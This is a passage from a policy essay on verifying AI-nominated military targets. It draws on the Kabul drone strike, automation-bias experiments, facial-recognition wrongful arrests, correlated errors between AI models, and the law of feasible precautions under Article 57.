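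None of these methods can detect an error that began outside the military's records. Suppose an armed group plants a commander's phone in a rival's house and tells several villagers that he has moved in, much as Iraqi leaders could have deceived US forces in 2003. The intercept and the villagers' reports would have no common ancestor in a provenance graph, because the military never recorded the group's plan. A held-back informant who had heard the story would confirm the nomination, and the nomination might survive the removal of any single source. To uncover the deception, analysts would have to ask how each villager knew and look for someone who had seen the commander, not just heard about him.

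## Confirmation sought after the machine has pointed

A source that shares no records with the software can still fail as a check on it. Analysts usually look for a second source because the software has already nominated someone, so they know where to look and what they are supposed to find. A drone over Karel's street collects its own data, but an operator who has heard that Karel is a fighter can easily mistake a man's long bag for a rifle.

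Cueing is the intelligence term for using one source's report to direct a second sensor or analyst to a person or place. Militaries need it because they will never have enough drones or informants to watch everyone. It is fairly harmless when the second source can plainly contradict the first, as a blank radar screen can contradict a missile alert. Cueing causes problems when the evidence is ambiguous, as with a bag, a phone call or a visit to a house.

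### Eight hours behind a white Corolla

The US drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 shows in unusual detail how a cued source goes wrong, although people, not software, chose the target. Three days earlier, ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, had killed 13 US service members and more than 100 civilians at Kabul airport. General Kenneth McKenzie, the commander of U.S. Central Command, described what happened next in a briefing (U.S. Central Command, 2021).

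In the 36 hours before the strike, US officers received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent threats, mostly from intercepted signals, and some of them conflicted. One recurring claim was that ISIS-K would use a white Toyota Corolla in its next attack. Other intelligence pointed to a compound that ISIS-K planners were using, and as many as six Reaper drones began watching it on the morning of 29 August.

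At 8:52 a.m. a white Corolla arrived at the compound, and the drones followed it around the city for eight hours. Its driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an aid group, Nutrition and Education International, and stopped at its office that day. At 4:53 p.m. a Hellfire missile hit the car in a courtyard about three kilometers from the airport, killing 10 civilians, seven of them children.

The table compares the strike team's interpretations with the innocent explanations, which come from McKenzie's briefing and Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike*.

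| What the team saw | How the team read it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A white Corolla stopped at the suspect compound | The car in the threat reports | The model was very common |
| A man handed over a bag | A match with how ISIS-K had attacked the airport | Ahmadi's boss gave him a laptop bag |
| Men loaded containers into the trunk | Explosives | Water, because Ahmadi's home had an erratic supply |
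| A large fireball followed the missile | Explosives in the car | A propane tank behind the car probably ignited |

The original lead was good. McKenzie said rockets flew from the same compound toward the airport less than 24 hours later. The mistake began when the team shifted its suspicion from the compound to a car that had stopped there. According to Stars and Stripes (2021), the military never found the Corolla that ISIS-K was actually using.

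This file might have passed a rule based on the number of intelligence disciplines, since it contained both signals intelligence and drone video. But the signals intelligence was about an unidentified white Corolla, and only the video was about Ahmadi's. The one report that seemed to link the two arrived at about 11:20 a.m., while the men were unloading bags and jugs. It said that an ISIS-K cell leader in Kabul was dropping off supplies, but many people in a city of millions would have been unloading something at that time.

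Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, reviewed the investigation and found "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns". Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021) reports that his team interviewed 29 people. Said described confirmation bias as reading a series of reports in a way that supports one assumption without considering alternatives. He told reporters that the same intelligence could have supported a benign reading of the car.

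McKenzie cited the eight hours of surveillance as evidence that the strike "was not a rushed strike". Watching for longer helps catch some errors, but it also gives an innocent person more time to do something that looks suspicious. Suppose an innocent driver has a 20 percent chance each hour of doing something that fits the threat reports, and an attacker has a 40 percent chance. After one hour, seeing such an act doubles the odds that the driver is an attacker. After eight hours, 83 percent of innocent drivers and 98 percent of attackers will have done so at least once, so learning that a driver has done so raises the odds by less than a fifth.

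The number of suspicious acts would still be useful to someone who knew how many an ordinary driver performs in a day, but the team had little basis for that comparison. McKenzie said US forces tracked many other people, but limited resources kept them from tracking anyone else as closely as the men in the Corolla.

### Experiments on following a machine's advice

In Kabul the expected answer came from intelligence reports. When it comes from software, analysts also risk what psychologists call automation bias, a tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies.

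Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested this with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's, based on the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was right.

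Participants changed their answers after 23 percent of recommendations. For advice from AI, the predicted rate was 20 percent among people who knew least about AI, 25 percent among those with a little knowledge, and 16 percent among those with the most. People who had failed every practice round switched after more than 25 percent of AI recommendations, compared with 18 percent for those with a perfect score. A military choosing people to check nominations should therefore consider how well they read imagery as well as how well they understand the software.

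The participants were ordinary adults with an average age of about 46. Horowitz and Kahn defended this choice by arguing that relatively junior personnel would do this kind of identification, and that there was no reason to expect them to differ from the public. A later experiment suggests that military personnel may differ. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey.

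In the easier rounds, where a careful participant could check the AI's advice against the picture, the cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 percent of trials and the public in 9.0 percent. These figures understate the problem because the total includes trials in which the AI was right. When the researchers looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, the predicted rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public.

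Military training is a plausible reason for the difference, but the experiment can't establish it. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when chatbots had made AI's mistakes much more familiar. The cadets also answered 77 percent of the practice questions correctly, compared with 52 percent for the public, although the adjusted figures account for this.

Both groups also appeared to reject correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, but that figure is harder to interpret. The number of trials is close to what one would expect if the researchers had counted every easy round with AI advice. If so, many of the "rejections" came from people who already had the right answer and nothing to change. Too much distrust can still be dangerous. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting the computer system's correct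 identification of the plane as civilian.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest effects. Participants saw eight aerial images in about five seconds, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. A robot then gave its opinion. The participant answered again and decided whether to fire a simulated missile. The robot had warned that it could make mistakes, and its opinions were random.

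| | 135 students, in a laboratory | 423 adults, online |
|---|---|---|
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Accuracy before the robot's opinion | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Rise in confidence after the robot agreed | 16 points | 16 points |

The last row is the most relevant to corroboration. The robot's agreement contained no information, yet it made participants considerably more confident. An officer whose own assessment matches the software's may feel similarly reassured, even if the match adds no information.

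None of these participants were trained intelligence analysts. The cadets were taking an introductory international relations course and received a little course credit for participating. Holbrook and colleagues wrote that their task "bears no resemblance to real-world military threat-detection procedures", and they deliberately made it hard enough to leave people unsure. An analyst with an hour and several sources would probably depend less on a machine than a student with a fading memory of one image. The percentages therefore shouldn't be used to estimate how often analysts approve bad nominations.

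The experiments may understate the danger in one respect, because participants always gave their own answer before they saw the machine's. An analyst who seeks confirmation of a nomination already knows what the software concluded, and may not have formed a separate opinion to defend.

*Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decision-making, found much more suspicion of machines. Participants considered ethical dilemmas with advice from a robot or a person. None of those advised by the robot described following it blindly, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." But another found it "useful for intel" while distrusting its advice. Someone with that attitude could think hard about whether striking a house is right, yet accept without question the software's identification of who is inside.

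### Police rules on facial recognition

US police have several years of experience with a similar safeguard. Many departments use facial recognition software to identify suspects, and their rules often treat a match as a lead that cannot justify an arrest without other evidence. Officers usually have days to find that evidence and are not under fire, so the rule should be easier to follow than its military equivalent.

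The Washington Post investigated in January 2025 whether police followed such rules. According to Biometric Update, the reporters identified 75 departments that used facial recognition, and 40 of them shared records of cases that had led to arrests. Seventeen of the 40 gave too little detail to show whether officers had tried to corroborate the match. Of the other 23, 15 had arrested people without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime.

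That is about two-thirds of the departments with usable records. The share of arrests could differ, because a department that did this once counts the same as one that did it every week. Departments that refused to share records could also be better or worse than the rest. The 17 vague sets of records would have made it hard for supervisors in those departments to check whether anyone obeyed the rule.

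Officers also missed evidence that would have cleared people. According to Fortune (2025), in most cases they failed to gather basic information such as alibis, and they ignored contradictory evidence, even DNA. The Post spoke to all eight people then known to have been wrongly arrested. Slashdot's *Arrested by AI* (2025) reports that police relied on problematic witness statements in six cases, so the evidence they had besides the match was not a reliable check.

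Two wrongful arrests in Detroit show why the wording of the rule matters. In January 2020 police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches after facial recognition software wrongly matched his driver's license photograph to an image of the thief. The department then adopted a facial recognition policy. It told Michigan Public (*It didn't make sense at all*, 2024) that the policy required three independent sign-offs and allowed officers to use a match only as a tip. But in February 2023 Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking she had not committed. Software had matched her photograph, and the victim had then picked her from a photo line-up.

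The three sign-offs added reviewers who could catch a poor comparison but had no new information about the crime. The line-up seemed to supply the missing second source. Under a rule that merely prohibits arrests based on a match alone, the officers could believe they had complied.

A June 2024 settlement of Williams's lawsuit closed this gap. According to the ACLU of Michigan, part of the civil liberties group that represented him, Detroit police may not arrest someone based solely on a match, or on a line-up that directly follows one. They may hold the line-up only if independent and reliable evidence already links the suspect to the crime. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

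The settlement also requires an audit of every case since 2017 in which police used facial recognition to obtain an arrest warrant. The ACLU's *Final Order of Dismissal and Settlement Agreement* (2024) gives the department's civil rights division 180 days to complete it. Beyond the eight known cases, the audit could show how often the old procedure led to bad arrests that never reached the news.

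Wrongful arrests have continued elsewhere despite the publicity. The ACLU of Georgia counts more than a dozen nationwide. The latest on its list are the arrests of Angela Lipps in July 2025, on a warrant obtained by police in Fargo, North Dakota, and of Beau Burgess in Orlando, Florida, the following month. These cases provide little evidence of whether Detroit's stricter rule works. Testing that would require comparing arrests and solved crimes in Detroit before and after the change.

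### A witness who picks the lookalike

The Detroit settlement treats the witness with suspicion, even though a carjacking victim appears to be an ideal independent source. She was at the scene, has her own memory of the criminal's face and has never seen the police database.

An eyewitness is a weak source of confirmation when facial recognition software chose the suspect. The software searches a large number of photographs for the face most like the one in the picture, so it can return a lookalike if the real criminal isn't in the database. The witness then sees that person among several others who were not chosen for such a close resemblance. ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition* calls this a "rigged lineup" and blames it for every wrongful arrest in Detroit that involved the technology.

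A likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence from a witness's choice. Suppose she would pick the real criminal from a six-person line-up 80 percent of the time. The chance that she would pick an innocent suspect, and therefore the ratio, depends on how that suspect came to be in the line-up.

| How police found the suspect | Chance she picks him if he is innocent | Likelihood ratio | Probability of guilt after she picks him, starting from 50% |
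|---|---|---|---|
| An anonymous tip | 10% | 8 | 89% |
| A search for the most similar face | 60% | 1.3 | 57% |

The rates are invented, but the direction of the effect is general. The witness in the second row is just as honest and observant, and her memory is just as good, but her choice is weaker evidence because the software has already selected for resemblance, the only thing she can check. A larger database makes this worse because the most similar innocent person in ten million photographs will usually look more like the criminal than the most similar in ten thousand.

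Williams's line-up was weaker still. The security contractor who picked his photograph had not witnessed the theft and had only watched the store's video. The picture that police gave the software came from the same video, so the contractor and the software both relied on the same footage and on Williams's resemblance to the thief.

Targeting software can create the same problem without comparing faces. If it nominates Karel because he often changes his phone and address, an informant who distrusts him for the same habits will probably agree. Even if the informant noticed these habits independently, the software picked Karel out of thousands because of them, so hearing about them again should hardly change anyone's mind.

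Detroit's solution would work well for targeting too. Analysts would need a different kind of evidence connecting the person to the armed group before consulting a source who could be misled by the resemblance. For Karel, this might be a witness who saw him carry ammunition. For a man nominated through facial recognition, it might be a record showing that he was in the relevant town on the relevant day.

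### Another AI model as the second source

A military under pressure to check thousands of nominations will be tempted to use a second AI model to confirm them. If that model analyzes the same file, it should not count as an additional source. If it analyzes a new satellite image, the image, not the model, may count as a source, and it remains a single source even if two models analyze it.

A second check can be useful, and a model can do it faster than a person. As with human sources, a second model helps less when it makes the same errors as the first. If two image models each mistake 10 percent of schools for military buildings, and half of those mistakes are about the same schools, both will be wrong about 5 percent of schools, compared with 1 percent if their errors were independent.

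*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) measured this kind of overlap in more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. With four choices per question, models that picked wrong answers at random would match about 33 percent of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but large and accurate models also tended to share errors when different companies had built them.

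The 60 percent figure should not be applied directly to targeting, because it comes from older models and exam-style questions. It also measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. Public accounts of Maven and Lavender give no comparable figure for the mistakes their components share. A military could measure this overlap by running both models on past nominations that investigators later found to be right or wrong. The most useful result would be the share of the first model's mistakes that the second also makes.

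Buying a model from a different supplier therefore does little to guarantee independence. The two suppliers may have trained their models on many of the same images, and at Minab both models could have read the same outdated label. Even a model with completely different training may be swayed by how staff phrase the question. Language models often agree with a suggestion in the question, so staff should ask "What is this building used for?" without mentioning that other software has classified it as a barracks.

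### Changes to Maven after the Minab strike

The US military has responded to the Minab school strike partly by giving software a larger role in checking targets. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, describes dozens of changes that US Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made to Maven. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts determine whether a building has a military or civilian use. Central Command also added more open-source intelligence to its targeting process and strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

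Adding open-source material is probably the most valuable change because it can bring in information from outside the military's databases. The Minab school's website, for example, did not depend on the old military label. A public source can still be wrong, as when a business directory is out of date, but it is unlikely to have copied its error from a classified database.

Flagging inconsistencies is also better than asking the software to score the target again, because a second score could repeat the first one's mistakes. A search for contradictions might find a playground at an address that the database lists as a naval facility. This only works if the software has access to the contradictory information. If an armed group secretly moved out of a workshop, the software would find no inconsistency until someone reported the move.

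The changes do not amount to a corroboration rule. The Yeshiva World's account mentions no minimum number of sources and does not describe what happens after Maven flags a problem. The second omission matters because officials reportedly bypassed warnings about old intelligence before the Minab strike. If commanders can dismiss a flag without explaining why, a better warning system may only increase the number of warnings they ignore.

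Maven also cannot correct outdated entries in the authoritative databases. Pentagon officials say it does not select or remove targets on its own, and that commanders still make the decisions. These limits are sensible, since automatic corrections could spread new errors, but they mean a person must act on the flag and then get the database changed. Otherwise the wrong label will still be there when someone next plans a strike.

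No public figure exists for how many bad targets the new checks have caught or missed. The military could produce one by testing the updated system on the Minab site, as the databases described it in February 2026, along with other schools, clinics and real military buildings. Passing the Minab case alone would prove little, because the developers knew about that mistake when they made the changes.

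### Blind review

Blind review is meant to restore a source's independence by hiding the expected answer from the person who interprets the source. The reviewer receives the evidence without the nomination, the software's score or the opinions of other staff. Scientists do the same in drug trials when they do not tell the people assessing patients who received the drug.

For a building, it could work as follows.

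1. A coordinator mixes recent images of the nominated building with images of similar buildings nearby.
2. A reviewer who does not know which one the software nominated describes the likely use of each.
3. The reviewer commits the answers to a record that nobody can later overwrite.
4. The coordinator reveals the nomination, and the reviewer may add a second opinion with the full file.
5. The certifier counts only the first answer as independent evidence.

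The third and fifth steps matter because people change correct answers. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people should deliberate before they receive an AI's recommendation. But participants in their experiments had already answered before they saw the robot's random choice, and most of those whose answer differed from it switched. An initial judgment only protects against this if the military keeps it and gives it weight.

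The other buildings serve as decoys, and if the coordinator already knows what they are, they can also be used to measure the reviewer's accuracy. Suppose a reviewer correctly identifies 80 percent of known military buildings but also calls 5 percent of known schools military. The reviewer is then 16 times as likely to confirm a military building as a school (a likelihood ratio of 16). Blind review would therefore give a military some of the error rates it needs to decide how much weight to give a second source.

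Decoys also add the most work. Examining 1,000 buildings at ten minutes each takes 167 hours. One decoy per building would double that to 333 hours, and four would raise it to 833, a full eight-hour shift for about 105 analysts. A military could reduce the work by using fewer decoys for obvious targets, such as an airfield, where an innocent reading is implausible. It could also run a software reviewer on all the decoys, since hiding the nomination from a model takes only computing time.

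Some work can't be fully blind. A drone crew following a car will guess that someone considers it suspicious. In Kabul, the team could still have sent unlabeled clips of the Corolla and several other cars to an analyst new to the case and asked which driver seemed to be preparing an attack. If the analyst had chosen a different car or none, the team would have learned how little the bags and containers proved. Informants' handlers can do something simpler and ask "Who lives in that house?" instead of "Does Karel live in that house?"

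The best argument against hiding information from a reviewer is that people miss things they aren't looking for. Said's investigators found that a child was visible in the Kabul video two minutes before the strike, and nobody in the strike team noticed. According to Said, the child was "100% not obvious", and a viewer would have had to be looking for one. A blind reviewer told only to describe the scene could easily have missed the child too.

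Reviewers should know the question but not the expected answer. Asking "Are there any children in this courtyard?" directs their attention without suggesting that the courtyard is empty. For a building, they could have lists of military signs, such as guard posts, and civilian signs, such as play areas, with instructions to search equally hard for both. A reviewer asked to use public information to find out what stands at an address in Minab would probably find the school, but might search for the navy instead if asked to confirm a naval facility there.

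Said similarly recommended that the Air Force adopt procedures to reduce confirmation bias and share information more widely among the teams involved, so that more people could ask what else they might be seeing. He also suggested red-teaming, in which someone is assigned to argue against the prevailing view. A red team knows the expected answer, so it is less independent than a blind reviewer, but it can use the whole file and ask for new evidence. The two would work well together if the blind reviewer answered first. Otherwise, wider sharing could reveal the nomination to the people who were supposed to judge without it.

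Hiding the nomination does not solve the lookalike problem. A witness who does not know whom the police suspect will still tend to pick the person who most resembles the criminal. Blind reviewers of Karel's phone calls would still rely on the outdated registration.

Long use of the software could also influence reviewers even when its answer is hidden. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* describes experiments in which people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers took it away. In one experiment, the errors did not decline over the later trials, and the bias extended to images evenly balanced between the two categories. The participants seemed to have learned the AI's way of classifying. A military that wants independent reviewers may therefore need to keep some analysts away from its targeting software altogether and give them enough regular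 imagery work to stay good at reading images without help.

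## When the law requires a second source and when one can be obtained

Commanders have a legal duty to check their targets, but the law does not specify how many sources they need. The main written version of the duty is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. Whether that includes getting a second source depends largely on how difficult it would be to obtain and how many civilians it might save.

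### Which states have to verify targets

More than 170 states have joined the protocol, including Germany, the Netherlands and Australia. Andorra, one of the newest members, joined in June 2025, according to the Dutch government's list, Overheid.nl's *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*. The United States, Israel and Iran are not members. The protocol mainly covers wars between states, so it usually does not apply when a member fights an armed group.

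States outside the treaty must still follow customary law, which comes from the general practice of states. Wolf thinks the duty to verify is probably customary in both wars between states and wars against armed groups. *When Intelligence Fails*, Joseph Orenstein's analysis of the Minab strike for Just Security, also treats Article 57 as binding custom. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* includes a duty to take feasible precautions to verify targets.

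The United States holds that an attack complies with the law if the commander reasonably and in good faith believed that the target was lawful. On this view, a commander who bombs the wrong building because of an inaccurate file may have acted lawfully, provided it was reasonable to rely on that file. An independent second source would be good evidence that relying on it was reasonable.

### When staff are in doubt

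If it is doubtful whether a person is a civilian, Article 50 of the protocol requires the military to treat that person as one. Article 52 creates a similar presumption for objects that normally have a civilian purpose, such as houses and schools. The Pentagon updated its manual in July 2023 to tell commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

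States have not agreed on how much doubt requires an attacker to presume civilian status. When Britain ratified Additional Protocol I in 1998, it declared that the presumption for persons applies only if "substantial doubt" remains after a commander has assessed the available information.

Rules that apply only in cases of doubt do little when a file is wrong but consistent, like Karel's. Just Security correctly argues that a functioning school falls squarely within the civilian presumption, but officers who saw only an old label for a naval facility might have felt no doubt. The duty to verify applies even to targets that nobody questions, so it covers such cases.

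A corroboration rule would go further and require staff to treat every software nomination as doubtful until other evidence supports it. The rule is sensible when the software's error rate is high or unknown.

### Why the law does not fix a number

A fixed number of required sources would be hard to apply to every attack. A crew that sees a tank firing at it needs no more evidence, while an analyst who knows a man only from his phone records may need several more sources. Nasu (2025), in *The Rule of Law in Armed Conflict*, describes obligations under the law of war as contextual. Natali Gbele writes in Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) that no general set of verification measures applies before every strike.

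The law also does not set a single level of certainty that could be translated into a number of sources. In *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, Schmitt and Schauss (2019) criticize the habit of asking whether a commander was "certain enough", as if one threshold applied to all targets. They argue that militaries do not choose targets this way in practice.

Article 57 does not specify a number of sources, but that does not make one sufficient. If a commander could phone a second source and the target is not about to move, a commander who doesn't call has not done everything feasible to verify the target. Two sources can also be too few. Suppose two informants say that a building is a barracks, but a one-minute search would show that it is now a clinic. A commander who strikes without searching would comply with a two-source rule but probably not with Article 57.

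### The Yugoslavia tribunal and the Israeli Supreme Court

In 2000 a committee reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the ICTY, the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. It called the duty to verify "high but not absolute". A commander must set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating intelligence and direct forces to use the available technical means to identify targets. Commanders and aircrews have some discretion over which resources to use.

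The requirement for an effective system matters because it applies before anyone nominates a target. A military that neglects its databases for ten years should not be able to excuse a bad strike by saying it had no current information at the time.

The committee also thought that reviewers should not necessarily judge precautions by one incident. If the precautions worked in a very high percentage of cases, a few failures would not prove them inadequate. The United States could cite its own figure of one misidentified target in about 900. That defense is reasonable if the mistake was random, but weaker if it exposed a fault that affects many other targets, such as databases that copy addresses from one another. The defense also requires a military to count its failures honestly, and ISAF never accepted that the Takhar strike was a failure.

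The committee recommended against a criminal investigation of the Chinese embassy bombing. It found that the crew had received the wrong target and that another agency had given senior leaders wrong information. The relevant crime required intention or recklessness, so simple negligence was not enough. The committee also criticized the review of the databases as circular, so its recommendation did not endorse the checks. It worked mainly from public documents, and NATO gave only general answers to its questions about specific incidents.

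Israel's Supreme Court set a more demanding standard when it ruled in December 2006 that some targeted killings were legal. According to JURIST's *Israel high court rules some targeted killings legal* (2006), the court required "well based, strong and convincing information" before the army treated a civilian as someone taking part in hostilities. The army also had to thoroughly verify its information about the person's identity and activity, and it bore a heavy burden of proof. After a strike, the court required an independent investigation into whether the army had identified the target correctly.

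The court specified which facts the army had to verify, but did not mention a number of sources. Those facts, "identity and activity", correspond closely to identity and class, so an army that confirmed a man's membership but never checked who was carrying his phone would not meet the requirement. The 20-second check that Abraham's sources described would be even less adequate, because it confirmed only that the target was male.

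It is less clear that the 2006 standard governs the strikes in Gaza. The case was about civilians who take a direct part in hostilities, and Israel could argue that membership in an armed group makes a person a lawful target. Even if that argument succeeds, the army has to verify that the people it targets are members.

### A second source that takes two hours

States usually describe "feasible" as practicable or practically possible, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. Wolf interprets this to mean that a check is feasible if its humanitarian benefit, mainly the civilians it saves, outweighs its military disadvantages. These can include delay, staff time, danger to troops and a lower chance of hitting a real target.

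Few rules of war allow this kind of comparison. A state can't deliberately bomb civilians, even if sparing them would be expensive. Wolf also distinguishes the comparison from the proportionality rule, which weighs expected civilian harm against the military advantage of the attack. A strike must still meet the minimum standards of distinction and proportionality, even if no further check is feasible.

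Suppose a second source takes two hours to obtain, catches 80 percent of mistaken nominations, and wrongly rejects 20 percent of real targets. These figures and the others in the table are invented.

| | 100 buildings listed as command posts | 100 vehicles that appear to be rocket launchers about to fire |
|---|---|---|
| Nominations that are wrong | 10 | 2 |
| Civilians killed by each wrong strike | 20 | 2 |
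| Civilians saved by waiting for the source | 160 | About 3 |
| Real targets that escape while the military waits | Few | Nearly all 98 |

A second source is clearly feasible for the buildings. The military would wrongly reject 18 of the 90 real command posts, but it could collect more evidence on them and strike later. The two-hour delay might matter if the occupants were about to leave or were directing an attack. Otherwise, saving 160 lives far outweighs the delay.

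Waiting to strike the launchers could cause more deaths than it prevented. If one in ten of the launchers that escaped went on to kill one person, about ten people would die. The two-hour source is therefore not feasible, but a faster one might be. A radar that detects a rocket leaving the vehicle can confirm within seconds what a drone's camera shows. A launcher parked in a garage for the night is closer to the first case, because it may stay there long enough for a slower check.

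A suspected militant at home is also closer to the first case. He might leave within two hours but will probably come back, perhaps the next evening. Unless he is about to take part in an attack, the military loses little by taking the time to check whether he is Karel or Karel's cousin. The reported Israeli practice of striking people at home therefore left more time for corroboration than a battlefield strike would.

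The calculation changes when a military wants to hit thousands of targets. Völkerrechtsblog gives a figure of nearly 2,000 targets in the first four days of the war in Iran. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, cite reports of about 5,000 in 96 hours. If each check took one person two hours, 2,000 targets would keep about 42 people working around the clock for those four days, and 5,000 would need about 104. The US military has that many analysts, though it might not have enough drones or informants. It could also have checked most fixed targets in the months before the war and done only a quick update before each strike.

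Wolf's comparison has two weaknesses. Civilian lives and military costs have no common unit, so two honest commanders could disagree about whether the same check is worthwhile. And a military can't estimate how many lives a check would save unless it knows how often its nominations are wrong. In Wolf's example, a precaution that halves the error rate is worth much more if 20% of nominations are wrong than if 1% are. A military that has never measured its error rate has little basis for arguing that a second source would not have been worthwhile.

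### Legal arguments about Minab

Most of the legal criticism of the Minab strike concerns the failure to check old information about a fixed site. Just Security finds the strike hard to reconcile with the duty to do everything feasible to verify the target. The United States could observe the building freely, and unclassified satellite images showed that its use had changed. The protocol also defines a military objective by the circumstances "ruling at the time", so the building did not qualify merely because it had been part of a naval base years earlier.

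Gbele cites another scholar, Milanovic, who argues that journalists identified the school using only open sources, so military staff could presumably have done the same. Prospect also points out that public information could have shown that the school was separate from the base.

This argument benefits from hindsight, because journalists knew which building to examine, while officers had thousands of targets. But comparing images and searching the web are quick enough to do even for a long list. The military would have fallen short even if the law required only a check of information that was already public, rather than two informants inside Minab.

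Gbele also argues that Article 57 requires commanders to verify the target and assess the software's reliability, and that having a person approve the output is not enough. This is a useful point, but testing the software would not have corrected the label.

Woodcock and Dorsey put more weight on what the military already knew. They cite a former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst who said in a Sky documentary that staff were supposed to revalidate developed targets every three to five years, but that facility records went much longer without review. The analyst also said that senior personnel heard repeated warnings and accepted the state of the database. Woodcock and Dorsey argue that, if this is true, continuing to use the records was a serious failure of precautions and arguably reckless.

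They also worry that fast software will change what lawyers consider feasible. If a military routinely approves hundreds of targets a day, a two-hour check may start to look impractical, and a commander who skips it may look reasonable. They defend steps that slow the process because these give people time to verify information and raise doubts.

Whether verification counts as feasible should depend on where the time pressure comes from. When a launcher is about to fire, the commander doesn't control the deadline. In a planned opening attack, the attacker chooses the date, the number of targets and the number of analysts. A military should not be able to make verification infeasible by choosing a pace that leaves no time for it. Delaying the whole attack might lose the military advantage of surprise, but that is a reason to check the targets earlier or to leave the unchecked ones for the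 second day.

A failure to verify is not necessarily a war crime. According to Lawfare, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and other officials said that the United States would not deliberately target a school. Whether a strike was deliberate matters for criminal responsibility, but it does not settle whether officers did everything feasible beforehand to verify the target. Orenstein concluded in March that a mistake based on an old database entry would fall well short of the intent required by the statute of the International Criminal Court, which the United States has not joined. But the UN fact-finding mission later found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

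Orenstein also thought commanders were unlikely to be criminally responsible for their subordinates' actions without evidence that someone had specifically warned them. CNN's later report that officials ignored alerts about old intelligence weakens this conclusion. But the alerts may have shown only that a record was old, not that the building was a school.

Orenstein thinks a US court-martial for dereliction of duty would be more realistic, because negligence can be enough to convict. Prosecutors would have to show that a particular service member had a duty, knew or should have known about it, and failed to perform it. That could be difficult in the Minab case, where several agencies and many years of missed updates may have contributed to the error. A corroboration rule would make responsibility easier to establish, because a named person would have to certify that specific sources were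 independent and recent.

### Arguments for and against a fixed number

The best reason to require a fixed number of sources is that everyone can tell what the rule means. US rules for ground forces in Iraq in 2003 required "reasonable certainty" that a target was a legitimate military objective. Two careful officers could disagree about whether Karel's file met that standard, but they would be less likely to disagree about whether it contained a second independent source for his identity.

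An auditor could also check months later whether the records show a second source, whereas it is hard to disprove that an officer was "reasonably certain". This check only works if the records are detailed, and many of the police records on facial recognition were not.

Requiring a specific number of sources also helps staff resist pressure. An analyst can point out that a file has one source when the rule requires two, which is harder for a general to dispute than an opinion that the evidence feels thin. The general can still waive or change the rule, as Israeli commanders reportedly did in October 2023, but that is a decision others can question, while a vague standard can weaken gradually without anyone deciding to weaken it.

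A strict two-source rule can reject the better-supported nomination, because one excellent source can be better than two poor ones. Suppose the odds that a nomination is right are 9 to 1. One source with a likelihood ratio of 50 raises them to 450 to 1. Two independent sources with ratios of 3 each raise them to only 81 to 1, so more than five times as many of those nominations would be wrong.

This objection is sound if the military knows how good the source is. But Colonel Klein thought he had an excellent informant at Kunduz. An exception for outstanding sources should therefore depend on a measured record, such as a camera's results on known faces, rather than on an officer's confidence in an informant.

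Setting a minimum number of sources also encourages people to meet it with whatever is easiest to find. An analyst under pressure may look for a second document instead of checking for a mistake, and a commander may assume that having two sources satisfies the law. Requiring sources to be independent, based on recent observation and relevant to a specific fact reduces this problem. It also makes the rule less simple than a count, because someone has to judge whether each condition is met.

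A military may have no informants to serve as a second source in a closed country or in the first days of an unexpected war. A rule that specifically requires human sources would also give armed groups an incentive to kill suspected informants, since doing so could protect their members. Recruiting people quickly to satisfy the rule could endanger them and produce unreliable reports. A rule that accepts any suitable independent source is safer, because a photograph of a man's face may confirm his identity without anyone approaching his neighbors.

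The last objection is that each additional source required causes the military to miss some real targets, which may go on to kill people. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on the target, so requiring the same number of sources for all strikes is hard to defend. A fixed minimum for particular kinds of strike is much easier to defend, provided commanders still make any further feasible checks.

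### Stricter rules for some strikes than others

Graded rules would set different minimums for corroboration according to the time available, the quality of the original evidence and what the military would lose by waiting. Schmitt and Schauss's criticism of a single threshold supports this approach, although it does not determine what the grades should be.

| Strike | Minimum evidence | Main reason |
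|---|---|---|
| Planned strike on a fixed building | A recent image and a public search for civilian use, plus a second independent source unless the site is unmistakably military | The building will still be there tomorrow |
| Person nominated because of behavior | Two independent sources each for class and identity, including one who saw the conduct or role that makes the person a target | Many civilians behave in the same way |
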